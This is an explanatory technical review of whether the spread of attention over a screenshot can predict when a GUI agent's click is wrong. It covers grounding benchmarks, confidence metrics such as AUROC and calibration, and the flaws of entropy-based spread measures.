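# Attention spread as a signal of whether a GUI agent's click is correct

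## How a GUI agent chooses where to click, and what a confidence score is for

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), viewing the screen and then clicking, typing or scrolling as a person does. Many agents work from screenshots alone because the structured descriptions that earlier agents used, such as a page's HTML, are often noisy or missing. Part of the agent's job is to find the point or region on a screenshot that an instruction refers to, which researchers call GUI grounding.

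A grounding error puts the click on the wrong thing, and some wrong clicks can't be undone. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives the examples of a sent payment and a deleted file. An agent could avoid some of this damage if, before clicking, it had a number that separated likely hits from likely misses. One candidate is the spread of the agent's attention over the screenshot, and another is the judgement of a second model that checks the proposed point.

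### From screenshot to click

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists a commercial agent's inputs as text, screenshots and a history of recent actions, and its output as a function call for the next action. According to Google's *Computer use* documentation, the developer must supply the client program that receives and executes each action. That program can block a click before executing it, so it is a natural place for a confidence check.

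*GUI-Actor* (2025), a grounding system from Microsoft and two universities, uses a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Suppose its input is a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and the instruction "switch to weekly view in the calendar". The model splits the screenshot into square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, about 2,650 of them if the image isn't resized first. Each patch becomes one visual token. A vision encoder turns every patch into a vector, and the language model processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction.

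Many agents write the click as text. The model generates a string such as x=0.125, y=0.23 token by token, as it would write a sentence, and ordinary software converts the fractions to pixels. In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) multiply the first number by the image width and the second by the height, then round. On the example screenshot, this puts the click at pixel (240, 248). Other agents write whole numbers on a fixed grid, with three digits for each axis.

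GUI-Actor's model emits a special marker in place of written coordinates. A small added network, the action head, then weights every patch by how well it matches that marker. These weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, are the patch attention for the click. Suppose four adjacent patches over the "Week" button get 0.2 each, a patch over a "Weekly report" link gets 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 is spread thinly over the rest of the screen. The simplest rule is to click the patch with the highest weight. GUI-Actor's fuller procedure keeps at most 20 of the highest-weighted patches, drops any whose weight is under a fifth of the maximum, and joins patches that share an edge into regions. It then adds the weighted centre of each region to the list of candidate points, since a small icon can straddle the border between two patches. In the example, both the button and the link remain candidates.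 A separate model, the grounding verifier, receives the screenshot with a candidate point marked and scores how well that point matches the instruction.

Both designs provide a measure of uncertainty, but the two measures are different quantities. An agent that writes coordinates as text assigns a probability to every possible digit at each position, and the uncertainty over those digits is its coordinate-token entropy. An agent that picks patches has a probability distribution over places on the screen, and the spread of that distribution is its attention dispersion. A result about coordinate-token entropy may therefore not hold for attention dispersion.

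### When a click counts as correct

In the standard test, an annotated box B surrounds the target, the agent proposes a point, and the click is correct if the point lies inside B and wrong otherwise. Every study that predicts "errors" on these benchmarks predicts this yes-or-no label, so what the label leaves out matters for all of them.

When a click is scored by whether it lands inside the target's box, a miss counts the same whether it is one pixel outside the box or across the screen, and whether it hits blank space or "Delete". The scoring can also ignore the type of action. *Bel* (2026), a paper on improving visual agents without further training, uses a scoring script that reads only the point, so an answer with a readable point counts as a click whatever action name the model wrote.

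A second valid target is a bigger problem for a study of attention. *GUI-Actor* shows a screenshot with the instruction "check shopping cart", where the words "shopping cart" in the middle of the page are clickable but the box for the correct answer surrounds only the icon at the top right. An agent that clicks the words does what the user wanted but scores zero. Its attention would reasonably be split between the two places, so the spread measure would be counted as correctly predicting an error, even though the user would see nothing wrong.

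The test also doesn't check whether the instruction is right. In a long task the agent has to work out its own next step, and that step can be wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which covers over 300 computer tasks with more than 2,800 subgoals, reports actions irrelevant to the subgoal as a separate failure mode from click-based mistakes. An agent that should have chosen "Save as" can click the exact centre of "Save" with all its attention on that button. A grounding score that compares the click point only with the agent's own instruction would not detect this error.

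### The two benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of tasks. ScreenSpot-v2 contains 1,272 instructions for consumer software on phones, desktops and the web. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes it as a corrected and re-annotated version of the original ScreenSpot. ScreenSpot-Pro contains 1,581 tasks in 23 professional applications across three operating systems, with higher-resolution screens. The benchmark's official page, the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025), lists Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB, Stata and Excel among the applications, along with tasks in the operating systems. Its counts add up to 977 text targets and 604 icons. The icons are much harder, at least for the 2025 models. For example, GUI-Actor's 7-billion-parameter version hit 55.8% of the text targets and 16.4% of the icons.

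That version scored 89.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 40.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro in mid-2025. A model that had the same backbone and training data but wrote coordinates as text scored 87.0% and 15.6%, so attention seemed to be the better design, especially on unfamiliar professional screens. By December 2025, Jiang and colleagues had raised the ScreenSpot-Pro record to 73.1% by letting a 72-billion-parameter model zoom in step by step.

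These figures are now out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra, a small difference that may come from the test set-up. *GUI-Lens* (2026), which runs GPT-5.5 on successively tighter crops of the screenshot, reaches 96.8% on ScreenSpot-v2, and *MHVF* (2026) lists GUI-Lens at 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Systems that mark a region instead of writing coordinates have improved more slowly. *Seg2Click* (2026), which predicts a mask over the target's pixels, scores 47.0%, compared with 42.2% for GUI-Actor on the same 3-billion-parameter backbone, and its largest version reaches 55.2%.

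As agents become more accurate, a confidence score has fewer errors to find, which makes it hard to measure how well any score works. At 92.7% accuracy, only about 115 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro clicks are wrong, and at 96.8%, about 40 of the 1,272 on ScreenSpot-v2. Li and colleagues worked with open agents that err far more often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, MAI-UI-8B was right 49.4% of the time and EvoCUA-8B 35.2%. It is unclear whether signals that find these agents' errors would also find the last few errors of a much stronger one. Attention spread is also mainly a signal for people who run open models, because a closed model like Google's gives developers a proposed action but no attention map.

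### What a confidence score is for

A confidence score is a number, computed before the click, that is supposed to be higher when the click is more likely to be correct. The agent carries out the click if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and it may escalate the decision to a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of proposed clicks that the agent carries out.

The table shows ten invented clicks, six correct and four wrong, each with two scores. The rows are sorted by score A, highest first. The fourth column gives the accuracy if the agent carries out the click in that row and all those above it.

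| Click | Result | Score A | Accuracy so far | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | correct | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | correct | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | correct | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 6 | correct | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 8 | correct | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
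| 10 | wrong | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.65 on score A, the agent carries out the first five clicks. Coverage is 50%, and accuracy on the accepted clicks rises from 60% to 80%. The agent avoids three of the four wrong clicks but also skips two correct ones.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct clicks above wrong ones, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct click has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six correct and four wrong clicks make 24 pairs. The correct click has the higher score in 20 of them under score A, so its AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

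AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the accepted clicks as the agent rejects more of them. Here it is the mean of the fourth column, 0.81. A perfect ranking of the same ten clicks would give 0.89, and a random one 0.60 on average. The highest possible AUARC depends on how accurate the agent is, so AUARC is unreliable for comparing agents. When Li and colleagues scored clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro by a weighted coordinate-token entropy, UGround-V1-7B had an AUROC of 0.900 and an AUARC of 0.513, while MAI-UI-8B had an AUROC of 0.790 and an AUARC of 0.797. The score ranks UGround's clicks better, but UGround hits so few targets that even a perfect ranking would give it an AUARC of only 0.592.

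Calibration, a separate property, is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct clicks. Score A is well calibrated for such a small sample. Its top five values average 0.83, and four of those five clicks (0.80) are correct, while its bottom five average 0.37, and two of the five (0.40) are correct.

Score B ranks all six correct clicks above all four wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. But it is badly calibrated, averaging 0.945 on clicks that are right 60% of the time. A developer who took 0.90 to mean a 90% chance of success would carry out all ten clicks and get four wrong. A threshold of 0.935 would have stopped exactly those four, but finding it would require labelled clicks from similar screens. Conversely, a score that gives every click 0.60 matches the overall accuracy exactly but can't separate correct clicks from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

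Real agents show the same kind of gap between confidence and accuracy. Li and colleagues averaged the probability MAI-UI-8B gave each token it wrote, over the whole response and not just the coordinates. On ScreenSpot-v2, this confidence was 0.952 and accuracy was 0.945. On ScreenSpot-Pro, confidence was still 0.939, but accuracy fell to 0.494. The entropy of an attention map is not a probability, so it can at best rank clicks until someone fits a conversion from entropy to error rate.

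### The argument under test

The case for using attention spread as a warning rests on four premises:

1. The attention map that someone reads out of the model is the one that decides the click.
2. The spread of that map reflects targets competing for the click.
3. Competing targets make a wrong click likelier.
4. Few wrong clicks occur without such competition.

If a spread-out attention map reflects competition, and competition causes errors, then spread-out attention is a reason to doubt a click. Concentrated attention is a reason to trust a click only if errors without competition are rare. If they are common, wrong clicks with concentrated attention will rank near the top for confidence and pass the threshold.

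No published study appears to have directly tested whether the entropy of raw patch attention predicts click correctness. The closest evidence concerns the scatter of repeated clicks (sampled-click dispersion) and the entropy of coordinate digits. It supports using attention spread as a signal only to the extent that these two measures behave like attention spread.

Each step is open to doubt. In an agent that writes coordinates, the digits determine the click, and an attention map taken from inside the model may match them only loosely. Spread can also reflect the target's size. GUI-Actor is trained to divide the weight equally among all patches that overlap the target's box, so a wide button should produce a wider map than a small icon even when nothing else on the screen competes with it. The shopping-cart example also shows that attention can be split between two places where either click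 would have worked.

The claim that few errors occur without competition seems the most open to doubt. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) inserts a synthetic target into a high-resolution screenshot, moves it across a 40 by 40 grid and records where each model misses. Accuracy drops in "blind zones" that differ between models and persist across backgrounds and target icons. Position alone therefore seems able to cause errors, even without a lookalike elsewhere on the screen. However, the test records clicks and not attention, so a model's attention map might still spread out when the target is in a blind zone. Attention spread would then still warn of the error, but for a reason other than competition.

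## Which attention map is read, and whether it decides the click

The first premise is that the attention map read from the model is the one that decides the click. A vision-language model has thousands of such maps. Its language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that work in parallel. Within a head, each token gives a non-negative weight to every token before it. These weights sum to one and set how much information the head takes from each token. The weights one token gives to the image patches form a map of the screenshot, so every combination of layer, head and token has its own map. *Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with 1,024 heads, so ten tokens would have 10,240 maps.

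These maps can differ in spread even for the same screen and instruction. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the "Week" button and another puts 0.9 on the "Weekly report" link. Each map is concentrated, but their average has 0.45 on each target and looks split. The model can therefore look uncertain because someone averaged the heads instead of picking one.

An ordinary head also gives weight to words, so its patch weights sum to less than one. Dividing them by their total turns them into patch attention, but hides how much of the head's weight was on the screenshot. A head with 2% of its weight on the screenshot can therefore produce the same map as a head with 80%.

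### Choosing heads in an untrained model

Xu and colleagues' method, TAG (Tuning-free Attention-driven Grounding), takes click locations from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model with 8.5 billion parameters, without any further training. It works in five steps:

1. A prompt asks the model to describe the element that the instruction calls for. An instruction such as "take a photo as input" never names the camera button, but the description should.
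2. For each token of the description, TAG ranks the heads by how much total attention they give to the image and keeps only the highest.
3. It converts the attention of those heads into a map of the screen. The conversion is necessary because MiniCPM compresses thousands of patches into a small set of summary tokens before the language model receives them. TAG multiplies the attention on each summary token by that token's own attention to the original patches.
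4. It averages the maps of the description tokens.
5. It drops patches below a threshold, joins the rest into regions, and clicks the centre of the region with the highest average weight.

The choice of heads matters a lot. When Xu and colleagues averaged all heads for the text "Search artists, albums and more", the map pointed to the search icon instead of the input field that contained the words. Even with selected heads, the method works much better for text than for icons. On phone screens in the original ScreenSpot, it found 88.3% of text targets and 29.3% of icons.

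*Trifuse* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by a different rule, keeping the six whose attention is least spread out over separate regions of the screen. On ScreenSpot, the untrained 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, reached 10.2% accuracy with attention from all heads and 58.5% with the six selected heads. In the paper's plot of all 16 heads in one layer for one screenshot, a few heads attend to the target, and most attend elsewhere or diffusely.

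This rule is a problem for using spread as a warning of wrong clicks, because it selects concentrated heads on every screenshot, including those where the click will be wrong. A head focused on the wrong button passes the filter as easily as one focused on the right button, so the selected map will tend to look concentrated whether or not the click is correct.

Ma and colleagues argue that attention alone is unreliable for grounding because it lacks complementary spatial cues. They add two maps, one from text recognition and one from automatic icon captions. Combining the three maps raises accuracy from 58.5% to 81.1% on ScreenSpot and from 8.0% to 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Some of this gain comes from a second pass over an enlarged crop. Without that pass, the combined map scored 72.7% and 9.2%.

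The case is much weaker for models trained to ground through attention. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the same additions raised the accuracy of GUI-Actor's 7-billion-parameter version (with the newer Qwen2.5-VL backbone) only from 44.6% to 45.8%. The claim is also about accuracy, and an unreliable map could still help detect errors if its failures looked different from its successes.

### Maps trained to place the click

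GUI-Actor avoids the choice among heads by adding one map for the purpose. The calculation starts with h, the vector that the language model's final layer holds for the special marker. The patch vectors come from the vision encoder and pass through an added attention layer, which lets patches of the same button share information. Two small networks then convert h into a vector z and each patch vector into a vector zᵢ, both of length d. The weight aᵢ of patch i is

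sᵢ = z · zᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The dot product z · zᵢ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension d. The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Since the sum runs over patches only, the map needs no rescaling.

If the target's box touches n patches, even partly, the ideal map p for training gives each of them 1/n and everything else zero. The training loss on the map is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's map a is from the ideal one:

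L = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / aᵢ)

If the model puts a total weight m on the target and divides it evenly, each of the n target patches gets m/n and the loss reduces to −log m. In the earlier "Week" example, m is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.22. The loss would be the same if the remaining 0.2 were all on the "Weekly report" link or all scattered elsewhere, because it penalises the total weight off the target but not its arrangement. The second premise requires the model to put leftover weight on plausible rivals, and the loss doesn't directly teach this.

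*GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trains the model's existing attention heads instead of adding a network. It appends an anchor token after the screenshot and the instruction, so that the token can attend to both. Each head's attention from the anchor to the screenshot patches is one map, and GUI-AIMA uses a weighted average of all the maps to choose where to click.

To set the head weights, the method finds the instruction token whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the patches overall. For each head, it adds up the attention from this token to the image, then applies a softmax across heads. The resulting weights are nearly equal. This sum can't exceed 1, so no head's weight can be more than e (about 2.7) times another's. In a small training run, this weighting beat equal weights by 1.90 percentage points on ScreenSpot-Pro.

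Training has a much larger effect. Ma and colleagues combined all the heads of an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, reading them from an instruction token, and got 3.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. GUI-AIMA's trained average, using the same model, scores 53.8% without zooming. This suggests that training makes many heads attend to the same place, or at least keeps the less useful heads from obscuring the useful ones. A split in GUI-AIMA's map is therefore more likely to reflect real competition between elements on the screen than a split in an untrained average.

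### How training changes the shape of the map

*V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in heatmaps from attention-based grounding models. Some weight leaked onto the background, particularly onto patches that resembled the target, and the weight on the target was spread too evenly for the model to tell the centre from the edge. *V2P* attributes the leak to a loss that rewards attention on the target without penalising attention elsewhere. This explanation is only partly right, because the weights sum to one and GUI-Actor's loss therefore can't reach zero until the background has no weight.

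V2P, which builds on GUI-Actor, penalizes each background patch in proportion to the square of its attention weight. A weight of 0.2 on one lookalike patch is therefore penalized a hundred times as much as 0.2 spread evenly over 100 patches, so training most strongly discourages attention concentrated on a wrong patch.

V2P's centre peaking replaces the flat target with a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped surface that is highest at the middle of the element and scales with its width and height. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor. Removing centre peaking lowers the score by 5.0 points, and removing the background penalty as well lowers it by another 3.2.

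A well-trained V2P map should have one peak and little weight elsewhere. This is good for accuracy, but spread would need rival peaks to be informative. If the penalty removes rivals mainly where the model has found the right element, the maps of wrong clicks will stand out more. If it removes them everywhere, the maps of wrong clicks will look as sharp as those of right ones. Accuracy figures can't show which of these happens.

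Large targets still produce wider maps when the label peaks at the centre, because the Gaussian widens with the element. GUI-AIMA uses a similar label, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the box's width and height. For a button exactly five patches wide and one high, the patch weights are 0.19, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.19, barely different from GUI-Actor's 0.20 for each.

### Attention while the model writes coordinates

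In *Zoom to Essence*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) read attention from an agent that writes its answer as text. Their method, ZoomUI, uses Qwen2.5-VL without further training. The model writes the corners of a box as [x1, y1, x2, y2], and the click is the centre of the box. ZoomUI reads the attention at the opening bracket and at each of the three commas, because the model is about to write a number at each of these positions.

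ZoomUI reads the map from one layer, about 70% of the way up the stack. For each patch, it takes the largest weight that any head gives at any of the four positions. Taking the maximum keeps every head's strongest peak, so one stray head can add a rival peak that would have nearly vanished in an average over many heads. ZoomUI uses the map to choose which part of the screen to enlarge, and the model writes the final coordinates after looking at the enlarged part.

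Liu and colleagues compared attention while the model predicts coordinates with attention earlier, when the model is processing the screenshot and instruction before it answers. In their examples, the early attention drifts to the edges of the screen, particularly the top-left corner, then moves to the target once the model starts predicting coordinates. They show this on a handful of screenshots and don't count how often it happens.

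The accuracy results give broader support for the later map. Choosing the enlarged area from it gave 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 72.8% on MMBench-GUI, which covers phones, desktops and the web. For the early map, the paper's table lists 18.1 and 17.3 with downward arrows, which could be either the accuracy or the size of the drop. The loss is large either way. Shallow and middle layers also gave poor results, and the last layers did worse than the one at 70% depth.

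A spread measure could be badly misleading on the early map. If most of the attention weight sits in the top-left corner, spread is low whether or not the model has found the target.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the corner attracts attention because the model reads patches from top left to bottom right and attends to the first tokens by default. They haven't tested this, but it resembles a known effect called an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that language models put heavy weight on the first few tokens of a text even when those tokens carry little meaning. They attribute this to softmax, which makes the weights sum to one, so a head must put weight on some tokens even when none are relevant.

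Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found a similar effect in images. Some patches drew high attention although they were irrelevant to the question, and removing them hardly changed the model's answers. GUI-AIMA's "visual-sink query tokens" are the instruction tokens that the method uses to weight heads, not image patches. The link to Liu and colleagues' corner is still a conjecture, partly because text usually comes before the screenshot in the input, so the top-left patch is the first image token but not the first token overall.

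An attention sink could distort spread in either direction. A dominant sink makes every map look concentrated, while a moderate one adds a false second peak to maps that would otherwise have only one. Both effects weaken the link between spread and competing targets, so anyone measuring spread would first have to find and remove the sink patches.

### Whether the map decides the click

| Method | Where the attention comes from | How the heads are combined | What sets the final click |
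|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | The model's description of the target | Average of the heads most attentive to the image | The map |
| GUI-Actor | A special marker | One added map, no choice of heads | The map |
| GUI-AIMA | An anchor token | Weighted average of all heads | The map |
| ZoomUI | The bracket and commas in the coordinates | Maximum over the heads of one layer | The written numbers |

GUI-Actor computes the click from its attention map, so moving the weight to another button moves the click. With the optional verifier switched on, however, the map only proposes and orders the candidates. In GUI-AIMA and TAG, the map also decides the click, provided the spread is measured on the combined map and not on one of the attention heads that form it.

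When a model writes its click as coordinates, the digits depend on the combined output of all its layers. An attention map from one layer captures only part of that process and is not converted directly into a click. A lower layer may already have moved information about the target's position from the image patches to other tokens. The map is therefore a correlate of the click, and how strongly the two are correlated has to be measured.

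TAG's results suggest that a model's attention and its written answer can be only loosely correlated. Xu and colleagues asked MiniCPM to locate pieces of text on web pages cropped to ten different shapes. On average, the boxes it wrote were right 48.1% of the time, while its attention maps were right 84.5% of the time. So in at least 36% of cases, the map was right and the written box was wrong. On tall, narrow images with a 9:21 ratio, the written boxes were right 13.6% of the time and the maps 80.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few images of such shapes.

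The comparison isn't perfect, since the two methods used different prompts and TAG reads attention from words rather than from the positions where the model writes numbers. But it suggests that a model can attend to the right place and still write the wrong number. A single sharp attention peak on the target wouldn't reveal that error.

Language researchers have also debated whether attention explains a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models, mostly recurrent networks, with an attention layer over the words. The attention weights generally agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention weights don't reliably show why a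 model gave its answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that weights chosen after training, separately for each input, don't belong to any trainable model. They trained complete alternative models to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. When they used the attention weights from the original and alternative models to guide a simpler classifier, the original weights were more useful. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

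In a model that writes coordinates, spread could be a good warning even if it doesn't cause the click, as long as it rises when the click is likely to be wrong. Jain and Wallace's result is still a problem, because if very different attention maps can lead to the same output, spread can change while the click stays where it is. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply gives some reason to expect that trained attention carries real information about the task, but not that its spread tracks errors. Both papers also studied small models in which attention sits close to the output. A GUI agent has dozens of layers between the screenshot and the coordinates it writes, so its attention could be less closely tied to the click.

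An intervention would be more informative than either argument. Researchers could shift the attention at the bracket and commas from the "Week" button to the "Weekly report" link and check whether the written coordinates move with it. Liu and colleagues report no such experiment. Their results show that attention at those positions often contains the target's rough location, but not that the model uses that location to write the coordinates.

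## Ways to measure how spread out the attention is

Even when an attention map determines where the agent clicks, its spread is a useful warning of a wrong click only if it reflects how strongly the map favors one possible target over others. This depends on the formula used to measure spread. The usual formulas, applied directly to patches, can depend more on the size of the target than on whether other targets also receive attention.

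### Six formulas and three maps

Suppose a map has N patches, with weight aᵢ on patch i. Six ways to turn it into a single number are:

- Entropy: H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ. It is zero when one patch has all the weight and log N when every patch has the same weight. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An even split over k patches has entropy log k.
- Normalised entropy: H / log N, which always lies between 0 and 1.
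- Largest weight: the highest aᵢ. A high value means concentrated attention.
- Top-two margin: the highest weight minus the second highest.
- Squared measure: 1 − Σᵢ aᵢ². This is the chance that two patches drawn at random, according to the weights, are different patches.
- Spatial variance: V = Σᵢ aᵢ |rᵢ − μ|², where rᵢ is the position of patch i and μ = Σᵢ aᵢ rᵢ is the weighted average position.

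Three invented maps show how these measures behave on a 1920 by 1080 screen with about 2,650 patches. In map A, the attention evenly covers the correct button, which is 10 patches wide and 4 high. Each of its 40 patches gets 1/40 of the weight, and the click is correct. Map B puts half the weight on each of two identical one-patch icons, 30 patches apart. Only one is the target, so the click is right half the time. Map C puts 0.99 of the weight on the wrong one-patch icon and 0.01 on the patch beside it.

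The entropy of A is 40 × (1/40) × log 40 = log 40, or 3.69 nats. For B it is log 2, or 0.69. For C it is −0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01, or about 0.06.

| Measure | A: correct button | B: two icons | C: wrong icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 3.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Largest weight | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Top-two margin | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Squared measure | 0.975 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
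| Spatial variance (squared patch widths) | 9.5 | 225 | 0.01 |

Entropy ranks A as the least certain map and C as the most certain, the reverse of the correct order. Normalised entropy, the largest weight and the squared measure give the same order. The margin can't distinguish A from B because it counts two patches of the same button as competing locations.

Spatial variance ranks A and B correctly, but only because the icons are far apart. For two equally weighted icons D patches apart, the variance is D²/4. If the icons in B were two patches apart, the variance would be 1, although the click would still be right only half the time. Attention split equally between two icons less than about six patches apart has a lower variance than the attention on the button in A, and icons in a toolbar are often that close.

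Variance also depends on shape. A search field 20 patches wide and 2 high covers 40 patches, like the button, but its variance is 33.5. *AutoFocus* (2026), a method that zooms in on likely targets, handles elongated elements such as text fields and sliders by estimating uncertainty separately for each axis. It gets these estimates from the coordinate tokens, not from attention.

The other five measures ignore distance, so shuffling the patches would not change them. Coordinate-token entropy also doesn't account for how far the click could move. Uncertainty in the hundreds digit could move it by hundreds of pixels, while uncertainty in the last digit moves it by only a few. Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to entropy in the leading digits. Whether distance should count is less clear when the aim is to predict the benchmark label, which is the same for a near miss and a distant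 one.

### Entropy and the size of the target

GUI-Actor's training explains the high entropy of map A. The model is trained towards a map that puts 1/n of the attention on each of the target element's n patches, which has entropy log n. This is 0 for a one-patch icon, 1.39 for a four-patch button and 3.69 for a 40-patch button. The better the model learns to produce this map, the more closely the entropy of its correct maps tracks the size of the element.

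Even an icon's position on the patch grid affects the entropy. The ideal map for a 20-pixel icon has zero entropy if the icon lies inside one patch. If the icon moves a few pixels and straddles a corner where four patches meet, the entropy rises to 1.39, twice that of map B.

Entropy has a standard decomposition that separates the two effects. Let mᵣ be the total weight on element r of the screen, and let Hᵣ be the entropy of the weights inside that element after rescaling them to sum to one. Then

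H = −Σᵣ mᵣ log mᵣ + Σᵣ mᵣ Hᵣ

The first term measures how evenly the weight is divided between elements, which is the competition the argument is based on. The second measures how widely attention spreads inside each element, which mostly depends on the element's size. In map A, the first term is 0 and the second is 3.69. In map B, the first is 0.69 and the second is 0.

Because of the size effect, patch entropy could rank clicks worse than chance on a set of screens with many tiny icons and many large, easy buttons. A map focused on a tiny icon has low entropy, but the click has a high risk of error. *GUI-Actor* lists icons smaller than about 10 by 10 pixels as a weakness, because a 28-pixel patch may not represent such fine detail well.

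### Measuring spread over regions

The remedy is to keep only the first term. An agent that works from screenshots doesn't know where each element begins and ends, but it can approximate the elements with regions of the map:

1. Drop every patch whose weight is below a fixed fraction of the maximum.
2. Join the remaining patches that touch into regions.
3. Give each region a score and rescale the scores to sum to one.
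4. Apply entropy or another measure to the regions' shares instead of the patch weights.

Map A now has one region and a spread of zero. Map B has two regions with equal shares, so its entropy is still 0.69, which puts A and B in the right order. Map C also has one region, because the faint patch beside the icon falls below the cut-off, so it gets the same perfect score as A.

GUI-Actor groups patches this way to propose places to click, but its limit of 20 patches would not suit a measure of spread. The limit would keep only half of the button's patches in map A, and because those patches have equal weights, the ones kept might not form one connected group. The measure could then count one button as several competing targets.

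*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) measures how spread out sampled clicks are by grouping them into regions. It samples ten clicks from the model and calculates the share that falls in each 14-pixel patch. It then drops patches whose share is below 0.3 times the highest share and joins the remaining patches that touch along an edge. The same steps work on patch attention, but results from sampled clicks may not hold for attention.

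A region's score can be the total weight of its patches or their average. Wang and colleagues use the average so that the score doesn't grow with the region's size. In the earlier example, the "Week" button had four patches with a weight of 0.2 each, and the "Weekly report" link had one patch with a weight of 0.1. With totals, the button's share is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and the squared measure is 0.20. With averages, its share is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and the squared measure is 0.44. Totals seem better for a map trained like GUI-Actor's, because that training rewards the total weight on the target. Averaging lowers a large target's score when its weight is spread over many patches, so the score still depends on size.

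Measuring entropy over regions comes from work on photographs. Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, added a region-based entropy to the training loss of image models. They reasoned that an object usually fills one or a few connected areas of an image, so attention should also fall in one or a few connected areas.

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure to find heads that locate objects in photographs. They first discarded heads that put little attention on the image. For each remaining head, they kept the image patches with above-average attention weight, grouped those touching at an edge or corner into regions, and computed entropy from the regions' areas. Across 1,000 image-description pairs, they counted how often each head was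 among the ten with the lowest entropy. Heads with higher counts had attention that overlapped more with the true object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

This is some evidence that low spread over regions is associated with finding the right place. But Kang and colleagues compared different heads, while warning of a wrong click requires comparing different screens using the same map. A head that is usually concentrated and correct could be just as concentrated when it is wrong.

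Calculating shares from area would also cause trouble on a screenshot. If a 40-patch button and a one-patch icon both pass the cut-off, their shares are 40/41 and 1/41, so the entropy is 0.11 whichever one has most of the attention weight.

### Where grouping fails

Grouping patches into regions can hide a split in attention between neighbouring icons. If two one-patch icons share an edge, they merge into one region, and the measured spread is zero even when attention is divided evenly between them. Patches of 28 pixels are too coarse for crowded toolbars, where clicking the neighbouring icon is an obvious risk. Smaller patches are more likely to leave a gap between the icons.

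With sampled clicks, however, small patches can make a single target look like several competing regions. Ten correct clicks scattered along a wide text field may land in patches that don't touch, and each patch then counts as a separate region. This problem may be rare for models that write coordinates. *GUI-Actor* reports that repeated samples from such models were mostly near-identical, for example (0.898, 0.667) and (0.899, 0.666), which are about two pixels apart on a 1920-pixel-wide screen.

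A cut-off relative to the maximum can also remove a large target. Suppose the 40-patch button has 0.8 of the weight, or 0.02 per patch, and a one-patch icon has the other 0.2. A cut-off at a fifth of the maximum removes every patch below 0.04, including the whole button. The icon is then the only region left, so the measured spread is zero even though four-fifths of the attention was on the button. Keeping every patch above the screen's average weight, about 0.0004, would preserve both the button and the icon, but it would also keep more noise.

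The opposite problem arises when the model has found nothing and the map is almost uniform. Every patch then passes the cut-off, and the patches join into one region as large as the screen. The spread over regions is zero, even though patch entropy is close to its maximum of 7.88 nats. A measure based on regions therefore needs a separate check for diffuse maps.

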